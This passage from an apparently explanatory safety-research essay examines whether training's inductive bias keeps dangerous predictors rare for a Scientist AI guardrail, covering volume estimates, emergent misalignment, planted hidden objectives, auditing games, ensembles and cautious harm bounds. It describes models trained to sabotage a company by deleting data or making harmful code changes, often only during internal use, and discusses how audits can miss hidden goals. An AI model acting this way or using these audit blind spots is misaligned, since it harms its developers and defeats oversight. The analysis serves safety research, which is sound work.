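3. Accept the new network with probability $\min\big(1,\,g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$, where $A'$ and $Q'$ are its accuracies. Otherwise, return to the old one.
4. Multiply the estimate of $g$ for the current combination by a factor $f$ greater than 1.

A random walk with no correction would spend nearly all its time among the most common kinds of network. The algorithm corrects for this by moving less often to combinations it estimates to be more common. Once the estimates are right up to a shared factor, the walk visits every combination about equally often. The algorithm then replaces the update factor $f$ with its square root and repeats the process until the updates to the estimates are negligible.

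Pakman and colleagues compared the typical network that fitted all the training images with one trained by gradient descent. These are the results for the smallest network on handwritten digits:

| Training images | Accuracy of the typical fitting network | Accuracy after gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

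They repeated the experiment with three architectures and two sets of images. The gap was always smaller at 600 images than at 30, though in a few cases it grew between 300 and 600. This may explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images and found that gradient descent did much better than guess and check. Yang and colleagues (2026) used more data and a method from molecular physics, and found that in many tasks the typical low-loss network did at least as well as a trained one.

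This result is encouraging for the safety bound because training seems to add less bias of its own as the data grow. But an enrichment factor measured on one dataset may therefore not apply to another, and the result concerns average accuracy rather than a rare dangerous subset.

The method could measure that subset directly if researchers replaced test accuracy with a danger score. It would then give the dangerous share of a band as a ratio of two counts, and it could measure shares far too small for plain sampling to detect, such as $e^{-500}$. Of the methods here, this comes closest to measuring $R_{\text{shell}}$, so in principle it could support an inductive-bias claim as well as refute one.

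The method takes a lot of computing time, however. The longest run, for a network with about 152,000 weights and 600 training images, took 645 hours, or almost four weeks, on a workstation with several graphics processors. Pakman and colleagues restricted the search to networks with at most five training errors and to a 10-point range of test accuracy, which they located by trial and error. A search for dangerous networks couldn't rely on such a range, because nobody would know in advance where to look. If the random walk never reached some isolated group of dangerous networks, the estimated share would be too low and the error would go unnoticed.

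Bengio and colleagues also mention stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent that in theory samples from the Bayesian posterior. It works on larger networks, but it would need an unrealistically long time to explore the posterior properly. In practice, it mostly explores networks close to the one it starts from.

### Do training signals single out dangerous predictors?

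Even if dangerous predictors are rare among those with similar loss, training can produce them often if it favours some property they share. To test for this, Bengio and colleagues propose collecting predictors with similar loss, labelling the ones that meet a proxy for danger, and checking whether the label can be predicted from anything that influences training, such as the gradients, the curvature of the loss or the optimiser's internal state.

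Suppose 5 percent of all networks in a band lie in flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, but half of the dangerous ones do. By Bayes' rule, the dangerous share among flat networks is higher than the band's average by a factor of

$$\frac{\mu(\text{flat}\mid\text{dangerous})}{\mu(\text{flat})}=\frac{0.5}{0.05}=10.$$

The largest such factor over all feature values is $e^{K_B(t)}$, so in this example $K_B(t)$ is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Training that always ends in a flat region makes dangerous predictors ten times as common. If it ends there half the time, the factor is $0.5\times10+0.5\times(0.5/0.95)$, or about 5.3.

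A strong link between some feature and danger would therefore refute a claim that $K_B(t)$ is small, but it wouldn't prove that training produces more dangerous predictors, since training might avoid that feature. Bengio and colleagues say the relevant quantity is the average weight that training gives to dangerous predictors, which can be much lower than the worst case.

They also say that failure to find a link would support the bound, but this depends on how many dangerous examples the researchers have. Suppose some feature occurs in 1 percent of dangerous predictors but only one in a million of all predictors in the band. Selecting for that feature could then make dangerous predictors 10,000 times as common. With 100 dangerous examples, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them has the feature.

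If dangerous predictors are as rare as the safety argument requires, researchers won't find 100 of them by chance and would have to make them. The diagnostic might then detect signs of how the predictors were made. The signs might also be inconsistent. *An Emergent Mirage* reports only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has stable signatures inside a network.

### The volume around a trained network

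We can also compare solutions by how much of weight space each occupies. The *local volume* of a trained network is the probability that a random draw from the starting distribution lands in its neighbourhood, the surrounding weights that give almost the same answers. Local volume measures the size of this region, while the learning coefficient describes how fast such a volume shrinks.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the probability that a randomly initialized network falls in the region around a trained network where the answers stay nearly the same. They start at the trained network and move in a random direction until the answers differ too much, usually when the average KL divergence from the original network reaches 0.01 nats. A direction contributes to the region's ordinary volume in proportion to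 $r^n$, where $r$ is the distance moved and $n$ is the number of weights. They average over many directions and weight each point by the starting distribution.

The power of $n$ causes trouble. In a network with 31 million weights, a direction that is 1 percent longer counts for

$$1.01^{31{,}000{,}000}\approx10^{134{,}000}$$

times as much. A few very long directions account for almost all the volume, and a sample of 100 or 1,000 directions will almost certainly miss them. The estimate is right on average, but nearly every actual estimate is far too low, often by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by sampling more often in directions that seem flat, using information that common optimisers already store, and correcting for the uneven sampling. Overestimates are rare, since the chance of exceeding the true volume by a factor of $k$ is at most $1/k$. They can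 therefore compare methods by preferring whichever gives the larger number.

For a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate a probability of one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. They also trained image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, including one that, like Goldstein and colleagues' networks, had a loss term rewarding errors on held-out images. This "poisoned" classifier ended up with a smaller local volume than the normal one, even though they measured volume on ordinary test images and not on the ones used for poisoning. Its volume was larger early in training and fell below the normal classifier's only after about 30,000 steps.

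This gives some support to the idea that a network trained to misbehave in hidden ways needs more precisely tuned weights, which would make it rarer among random networks. If the same were true of dangerous predictors, it would support the sparsity argument. But one poisoned classifier that was simply bad at recognising images is weak evidence about a predictor with a goal.

The estimates are also much too imprecise to show whether a dangerous solution is a million times rarer than an honest one. That requires knowing the ratio of their volumes to within about six orders of magnitude, but the volumes have exponents in the hundreds of millions. An error of one part in a million in an exponent of 360 million would shift the answer by 360 orders of magnitude. Some errors may cancel when researchers compare similar networks, but Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates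 are to the true volumes.

The neighbourhood of an honest predictor may also contain dangerous ones. The rare false "safe" considered earlier adds only 0.0000016 nats to the average loss, so a change that introduced it could easily stay within the limit of 0.01. A much smaller limit doesn't solve this, because at one millionth of a nat, rounding errors made the measurement on the classifiers fail. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring behaviour on a narrow set of inputs, such as maths problems. On a set of guardrail questions, the false "safe" would add much more to the average loss.

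Measurements of local volume can more easily refute an inductive-bias claim than support one. The volume around one dangerous network is a lower limit on the volume of all dangerous networks. If we also knew the total volume of its loss band, that limit could show that the dangerous share is too high. But a small volume around one dangerous network wouldn't show that the share is low, because there may be many other dangerous networks, some with much larger neighbourhoods.

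Scherlis and Belrose also propose measuring the set of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, but they have not yet done so. For dangerous behaviour, the measurement would give almost exactly the probability that the safety claim is about.

### Narrow and general solutions to the same task

When two solutions fit the same training data, we can look for an inductive bias by checking which one training finds and how hard the other would have been to learn. Emergent misalignment is one such case, because a model trained to give bad answers in one field could learn to do so only in that field or become generally misaligned.

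*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 training schedules, which varied the size of the training steps over time, on one model in one field. None produced a model with a similar or lower loss on the narrow task that behaved better elsewhere. The general solution thus seems to be favoured in this setting, and adjusting the step size was not enough to avoid it. The experiment doesn't show whether a narrow solution with the same loss is hard for gradient descent to reach or doesn't exist for this model.

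To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could force the narrow solution by penalising changes to the model's other answers, then compare the two solutions at the same loss. One measure is how far each has moved from the original weights. Suppose the general solution moves 3 units and the narrow one 5, and that small moves are more probable according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 unit for each weight. The general solution then has a higher density by a factor of

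$$e^{(5^2-3^2)/2}=e^8\approx3{,}000.$$

Comparing the density at two points ignores the volume around them, so it could favour the wrong solution if one has much more room for variation. It would still be more informative than a list of the possible solutions, which is all that counting arguments usually provide.

The same kind of experiment could test the independence assumption behind the sparsity argument. Researchers could train a predictor to understate one hazard and then check its estimates for unrelated hazards. If those estimates fell too, the errors would be shared and the assumption would be wrong. If they didn't, the result would support the assumption, but only for the hazards tested and for errors introduced this way. Because the researchers would cause the first error deliberately, either result would be evidence about how errors spread but not about how often they arise in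 ordinary training.

### Planting a goal on purpose

Researchers can also train a hidden objective into a model to see how much this raises the loss and whether anyone can find the objective. Suppose they train a model to give a false "safe" verdict on rare occasions, and its average loss rises by only 0.00001. This would refute a claim that all predictors with that fault have a noticeably higher loss. A large increase wouldn't confirm the claim, because another way of producing the fault might raise the loss less.

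Planted objectives also help address the problem that, after an audit, nobody knows whether it caught everything. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* calls this problem validation. In a blind auditing game, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025, one group knows what is wrong with a model and auditors who don't know try to find out, so it is possible to measure how often the auditors succeed. This is the detection rate $d$ in the sampling calculation. If auditors found the planted objective in 33 models out of 33, the 95 percent lower limit on $d$ would be $0.05^{1/33}$, or about 91 percent, for objectives of that kind.

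*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that such results apply to objectives that nobody planted. The study used 33 models finetuned from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, such as incorrect rules for baking cakes. Others had become misaligned through narrow training, had learned a preference for cats from number sequences, or had learned to hide a secret word while giving hints about it.

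The researchers fed unrelated web text to each model before and after its specialized training and recorded the difference in its internal activity on the first five tokens. They averaged this difference over 10,000 texts, then translated it into words or added an amplified version back to the model. The words often revealed the subject of the training. For the model trained to favor cats, they included "cat" and "kitty", and when the researchers amplified the difference, the model told a joke about cats instead of one about a barista. An AI agent given these results identified the general objective more than twice as well as agents that could only talk to the models, and specific details over 30 times as well.

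The researchers suspect that these traces are a kind of overfitting, caused by training examples that all share one theme. When they removed the traces, the models did worse on the themed training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly eliminated the traces, though in some cases the model then failed to learn the objective properly. The researchers therefore warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models that acquire a behaviour through broad training. Auditors may not find such clear traces of real hidden goals.

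Anthropic ran a related test with three versions of an internal model, which it had trained to sabotage the company by deleting data, making harmful changes to code or giving unhelpful answers. The models generally did this only during internal use, so an audit that looked elsewhere could miss it. If an audit misses such a model, its failure to find problems in other models is weak evidence that they have none. An audit that finds the sabotage may still miss a model that is trying to avoid detection, because Anthropic didn't train these models to hide what they did.

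The main weakness of planted goals as evidence is that researchers supplied the pressure that produced them. In a Scientist AI predictor, a hidden goal would have to arise without that pressure. Successfully planting a goal shows that the network can have it, but not how often it would arise without help. Failure to plant one would be slightly more informative, since it would suggest that the goal is hard for the network to represent or for training to reach, though other methods might succeed.

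Researchers also usually plant goals in an existing chat model, which already has features for deceit, planning and pleasing people. A predictor trained from random weights would develop its own features alongside any goal it acquired, and might store that goal in a form that auditors of chat models have never encountered.

### From small networks to large ones

Most of the precise measurements come from networks small enough to count or to train hundreds of times. Some properties change with network size or the amount of data, which a single experiment would miss. In Pakman and colleagues' results, the advantage of gradient descent on handwritten digits fell by more than half as the number of images grew from 30 to 600. Fehlauer and colleagues' larger language models converged across different seeds, but their smaller ones did not.

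A small network stops improving at a loss that a large one passes early in training, so the loss bands where a powerful predictor ends up may contain no small networks. The theorem's $R_{\text{shell}}$ covers every band, including these, which are the most worrying by the argument that danger requires competence. Experiments on small networks can refute the claim by finding a band with too many dangerous predictors, but they can't show that the remaining bands are safe.

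Some dangers may also arise only in models above a certain level of ability. An image classifier with 76,000 weights has no model of people, of its own training or of the guardrail, so it couldn't scheme even if training strongly favoured schemers. Experiments at that scale can measure how errors spread through a network, but finding no hidden goals would be very weak evidence about more capable models.

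The language models in *PolyPythias* range from 14 million to 410 million weights, a factor of 29. A predictor with a trillion weights would be about 2,400 times larger than the biggest of them. A trend fitted over that range could still hold at a trillion weights, but we would have no strong reason to expect it to.

Researchers could make the extrapolation more credible by predicting the results for the next model size before training at that size. They might measure the average error on hazard questions and how strongly the errors are correlated at 10 million, 100 million and a billion weights, then publish a forecast for 10 billion. A wrong forecast would refute the claimed trend, while a series of correct ones would give some support for it at the next size. They would have to forecast quantities like these rather than the number of dangerous predictors, because at the rates the safety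 argument needs, a few dozen runs at each size would almost certainly produce none, whether or not the trend was right.

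## Can the design make less depend on inductive bias?

A few hundred training runs can't show that dangerous predictors are very rare, so designers might do better to change the system so that less depends on which predictor training returns. They can weight dangerous errors more heavily in training, so that fewer predictors that make them reach a low loss. They can also consult several models and act only when they agree, or withhold answers when the estimates are doubtful. Each measure still relies partly on inductive bias.

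### Giving safety questions more weight

The false "safe" raises the loss on its own question by 1.6 nats, but it barely changed the average loss because that question made up only a millionth of training. If instead a share $\tau$ of training questions concern safety, and the predictor gives a false "safe" on a share $f$ of them, the average loss rises by $\tau\times f\times 1.6$ nats.

| Safety share of training, τ | Wrong on all of them | Wrong on 1% | Wrong on 1 in 10,000 |
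|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.00016 | 0.0000016 | 0.000000016 |
| 1% | 0.016 | 0.00016 | 0.0000016 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.0016 | 0.000016 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.00008 |

If researchers can notice a rise of 0.001 nats in the loss, they can detect errors on 1 percent of safety questions by devoting about 6 percent of training to safety. They would need 63 percent to detect errors on one safety question in 1,000, and no share is enough to detect errors on one in 10,000. Reporting the loss on safety questions separately would help, because the rise would then be $1.6f$, where $f$ is the fraction of safety questions with errors, and would not depend on τ, the share of training devoted to safety. But the entropy of the answers would still obscure the rise.

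In Requirement 5.17 of the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues set a floor of this kind. The questions the guardrail asks about a harm $H$ must make up at least a fixed positive share of training, but they don't say how large. The floor applies to the total for that harm, so a small group of questions within it can still have almost no weight. The total may be small too if there are many harms. If 1,000 harms split a tenth of training equally, a predictor that is wrong on every question about one of them adds 0.00016 nats to the loss, well below the 0.001 that researchers could notice.

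The designers' choice of safety questions also matters. In the earlier example, ignoring the effect of releasing an answer added only 0.0000006 nats, because the release made a difference in one safety question in 1,000. If it made a difference in all of them, the same flaw would add 0.0006 nats, a thousand times as much. But to choose such questions, someone has to know where a release matters.

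Bengio and colleagues define the safety questions to include every question whose answer could change the probability of $H$. Nobody can list them all, since finding them would require the kind of predictor that the designers are trying to train. An error on a question that training never samples adds nothing to the loss at any value of τ, so the predictor's answers to such questions still depend on inductive bias.

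### Acting only where models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose a method that doesn't rely on any single model being right. Their learner imitates a person, the demonstrator, as in Cohen and Hutter's later case for the safety of imitation. It starts with many models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it watches. At each step, it does the following:

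1. Rank the models by their current weight.
2. Keep every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. Give each possible action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. Choose an action with those probabilities, and use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to act.

Suppose the learner keeps three models, which put the chance that the demonstrator sends an email at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the chance that she waits at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any model gives it, so it sends the email with probability 0.3, waits with probability 0.1, and asks her the remaining 60 percent of the time. If the true model is among the three, the learner never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than she would. Inductive bias therefore only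 has to rank a good solution near the top, rather than first, as it must with a single trained network.

The true model is likely to stay there. Let $w$ be its weight, $P^*(z)$ the probability it gives to an observation $z$, and $M(z)$ the average probability over all the models. After the observation, its weight is $wP^*(z)/M(z)$. Since the true model generates the observations, the average of the inverse weight is

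$$\sum_z P^*(z)\,\frac{M(z)}{w\,P^*(z)}=\frac1w\sum_z M(z)\le\frac1w.$$

The inverse weight therefore never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of $k$ is at most $1/k$. If the true model starts with a weight of one in 1,000, the chance that its weight ever falls below one in 100,000 is at most 1 percent. Cohen and colleagues accordingly prove that the true model stays among the kept models at every step with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$.

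They also limit how often the learner asks for help. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb E\sum_t\theta_t^3\le\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Because the sum is finite, the learner can't keep asking at a constant rate forever. But with two actions, $w$ at one in 1,000 and α at one in 100,000, the limit is about $5\times10^{19}$, so a learner could ask at every step for longer than any practical use without exceeding it. Cohen and colleagues call the limit's dependence on $w$ a weakness and suggest letting the learner watch the demonstrator for a while first, which usually raises the true model's weight.

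Their toy experiment went much better than the formula guarantees. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and picks four yes-or-no features of a restaurant for each of three fussy clients, who leave if their recommendations clearly come from the wrong probabilities. The learner considered 531,441 models of the demonstrator, with α at $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or roughly 4 percent of the times a client needed a recommendation, and no client ever left. With equal prior weights, the formula's limit for this setup is about $2\times10^{50}$.

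Another of their theorems shows that events very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the learner, but the guarantee is much weaker for the learner. With the toy experiment's settings, my rough calculation from the formula is that the theorem is useful only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$.

All of these results assume *realizability*, meaning that the true model is among those the learner considers. Cohen and colleagues write that this assumption is infeasible in many contexts, since a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They hope a close approximation would be enough, but leave that question to future work.

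Using the method for a Scientist AI guardrail raises a further problem, because a demonstrator can always show what she would do, but nobody can supply the true probability that an answer will lead to a disaster. Where the learner would have asked the demonstrator for help, the guardrail would have to withhold the answer.

### Several trained networks may share the same fault

Training a neural network produces one model, not a ranked list of models with weights. The obvious substitute is an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately from different random seeds, where disagreement between the networks is a sign of uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which an imitator handed control to the demonstrator when an ensemble disagreed enough, or when its own action differed too much from the demonstrator's. This made the imitator more robust,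 although the setting restarted after each attempt.

Critics of the agreement method on AI safety forums objected that networks from the same training process may all have the same fault. If training tends to produce a harmful solution, it will tend to produce the same one with a new seed. They also doubted that one good model would stay near the top. For example, every realistic model of a person might capture some of her habits and miss others. If a habit that only the harmful models happened to capture becomes important for a while, the good ones lose weight and may drop out. Defenders replied that a harmful model would lose most of its own weight after a single wrong prediction, and that the method at least reduces the problem to finding sufficiently different models. That seems fair, but finding them may be most of the problem.

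Suppose 1 percent of training runs produce a network that misses a certain hazard, and the guardrail releases an answer only if all five networks in an ensemble consider it safe. If the faults are independent, the chance that all five miss the hazard is

$$0.01^5=10^{-10}.$$

Now suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that the training data or the architecture gives every network the fault. The chance that all five miss the hazard is then at least 0.1 percent, ten million times higher, and adding more networks cannot bring it below that.

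The BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues trained show both situations. The copies averaged 19 percent accuracy on sentences with swapped nouns, so in a random group of ten, at least one would be right on up to 88 percent of those sentences. On the passive sentences that nearly every copy misread, no copy scored above 4 percent, so at least one of the ten would be right on at most 34 percent, and probably far fewer. An ensemble would therefore have given less warning of the passive error than of the swapped-noun error, even though training produced the passive error more reliably.

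Networks with separate pretraining, like some of Chang and colleagues' models, should make a somewhat better ensemble, but larger networks tend to agree more across seeds. That agreement is good if they are converging on the posterior, but we can't tell from an ensemble whether they are converging on a shared mistake instead. Varying the architecture and the training data as well as the seed would probably make shared mistakes less common, but some would remain because every version has to learn from records that people made.

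### Cautious estimates of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the agreement idea to theories about the world. The usual Bayesian estimate of harm is a weighted average over theories, so a correct theory with little weight may hardly affect it. The paper's cautious estimate is the highest chance of harm under any plausible theory. Suppose three theories have weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the chance of harm under them is 0.1, 0.2 and 60 percent respectively. The average is about 1.9 percent. If the third theory counts as plausible, the cautious estimate is 60 percent.

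The result has two main versions. The first assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. After enough of them, the guardrail can use the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm, and that theory's estimate of harm will be at least as high as the true probability. The proof gives no bound on how many observations are enough. The second version allows the distribution to change over time. It keeps theories by the same rule as the imitation learner. If α is below $\delta w$, where $w$ is the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the highest estimate among the kept theories is never below the true probability of harm.

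Choosing α is difficult. Suppose the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe, so its prior weight is $2^{-1000}$, and we accept a 5 percent chance of failure. Then α has to be below about $5\times10^{-303}$. Now suppose we add a 100-bit clause to the true theory saying that releasing this particular answer causes a disaster. If the data don't bear on the clause, the new theory has about $10^{-30}$ of the true theory's weight. Once the true theory has gained substantial weight, the new one is far above the cutoff, and the guardrail withholds the answer. A similar clause exists for every answer, so the guardrail would withhold them all.

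Data that don't bear on a hazard can't change the relative weights of theories that differ only about that hazard, so we can't rely on data to give the true theory more weight before we raise α. If the hazard is real and takes 30 bits to describe, the theory that includes it has about a billionth of the weight of the theory that leaves it out. A guardrail with α at one in a million would then exclude the true theory. So choosing α means guessing how complicated a real hazard might be, and that guess depends more on the prior than on the evidence.

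A small α can help when the data can't yet separate two theories. Suppose one theory says that the system's records show harm whenever harm has happened, and another says that they show only what the recording device registers. The two agree until someone tampers with the device. If α is small enough for the guardrail to keep both, the guardrail can refuse the first act of tampering, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harm.

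#### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features pay, so there are 1,024 possible theories. The game ends in an explosion if a payout exceeds a threshold. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls each, they compared the cautious guardrails with a guardrail that used the average estimate and another that was told the true theory.

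With α close to zero, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every pull, which led to few explosions and low rewards. With α close to one, it rarely rejected anything and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as the guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. For pulls with a true explosion risk of 50 percent, the guardrails with large α usually underestimated the risk. In this experiment, the cautious method let the user choose how careful to be but did not clearly improve on ordinary averaging.

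*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes its experiments as toy settings, in which the guardrails could calculate the posterior exactly. A real guardrail would use a network's approximation. Bengio and colleagues list this approximation among their open problems, along with the risk that an agent proposing actions learns to exploit errors in the estimate.

#### Theories that the network never considers

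These bounds also require the true theory to have nonzero prior weight. The July 2026 paper makes the same assumption for Scientist AI, on the grounds that natural language and computer code can express any known scientific theory. If none of the theories is exactly right and the observations are independent, the posterior settles on those with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. KL divergence averages over observations, so the closest theory may be badly wrong about a rare hazard, just as a predictor with a small loss gap may be.

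A network can also miss a theory that has plenty of weight in the exact posterior. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, regards this as the most serious kind of approximation error. Wrongly including a theory may make the guardrail too cautious, but the guardrail still takes the right theory into account. If the network omits a plausible theory, drawing more samples won't reveal the gap, because the network almost never generates that theory.

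Bengio proposes generating some theories with a more exploratory model and ensuring that the system considers every theory in the scientific literature. The guardrail would then miss only theories that people have also missed, which would be a real gain for known hazards. For a hazard that no one has described, the guardrail would still depend on which theories the exploratory model tends to generate, which is another inductive bias.

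### Abstaining, and checking explanations

A simpler measure is to leave a margin for error. Bengio and colleagues show that if the predictor's error on a question is at most ε, an estimate below $h-\varepsilon$ guarantees that the posterior is below $h$. With a limit of 1 percent and an error of at most 0.3 percentage points, the system could release an answer when its estimated probability of harm is below 0.7 percent. But to verify that harm is less likely than one in a million, the error must also be below one in a million. A loss gap of 0.01 permits an average error of 0.07, which is too large for any limit below 7 percent.

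The margin also covers only questions where the error is below ε. Bengio and colleagues suggest training an explicit estimator of the predictor's error so that the guardrail can adjust its threshold. But the estimator would also be a trained model, and it could be overconfident on the same rare questions. Bengio and colleagues also point out that abstaining is not always the cautious choice. A mental-health chatbot that goes silent when a user is in crisis may do more harm than one that replies imperfectly.

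Consistency checks on explanations rule out some predictors whose loss on separate questions would be acceptable, but they usually still permit a range of answers. If the predictor gives one statement a probability of 0.6 and another 0.5, it can consistently give any probability from 0.1 to 0.5 that both are true. Adding more statements narrows the range only if the predictor has got some of them right.

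Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and whether the predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". They report no results yet. Failing these tests would be clear evidence of a fault, and training on pairs of such statements could remove some faults. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the tests wouldn't cover knowledge a network can't put into words. Whether the network's answers draw on that knowledge depends on how training has connected them.
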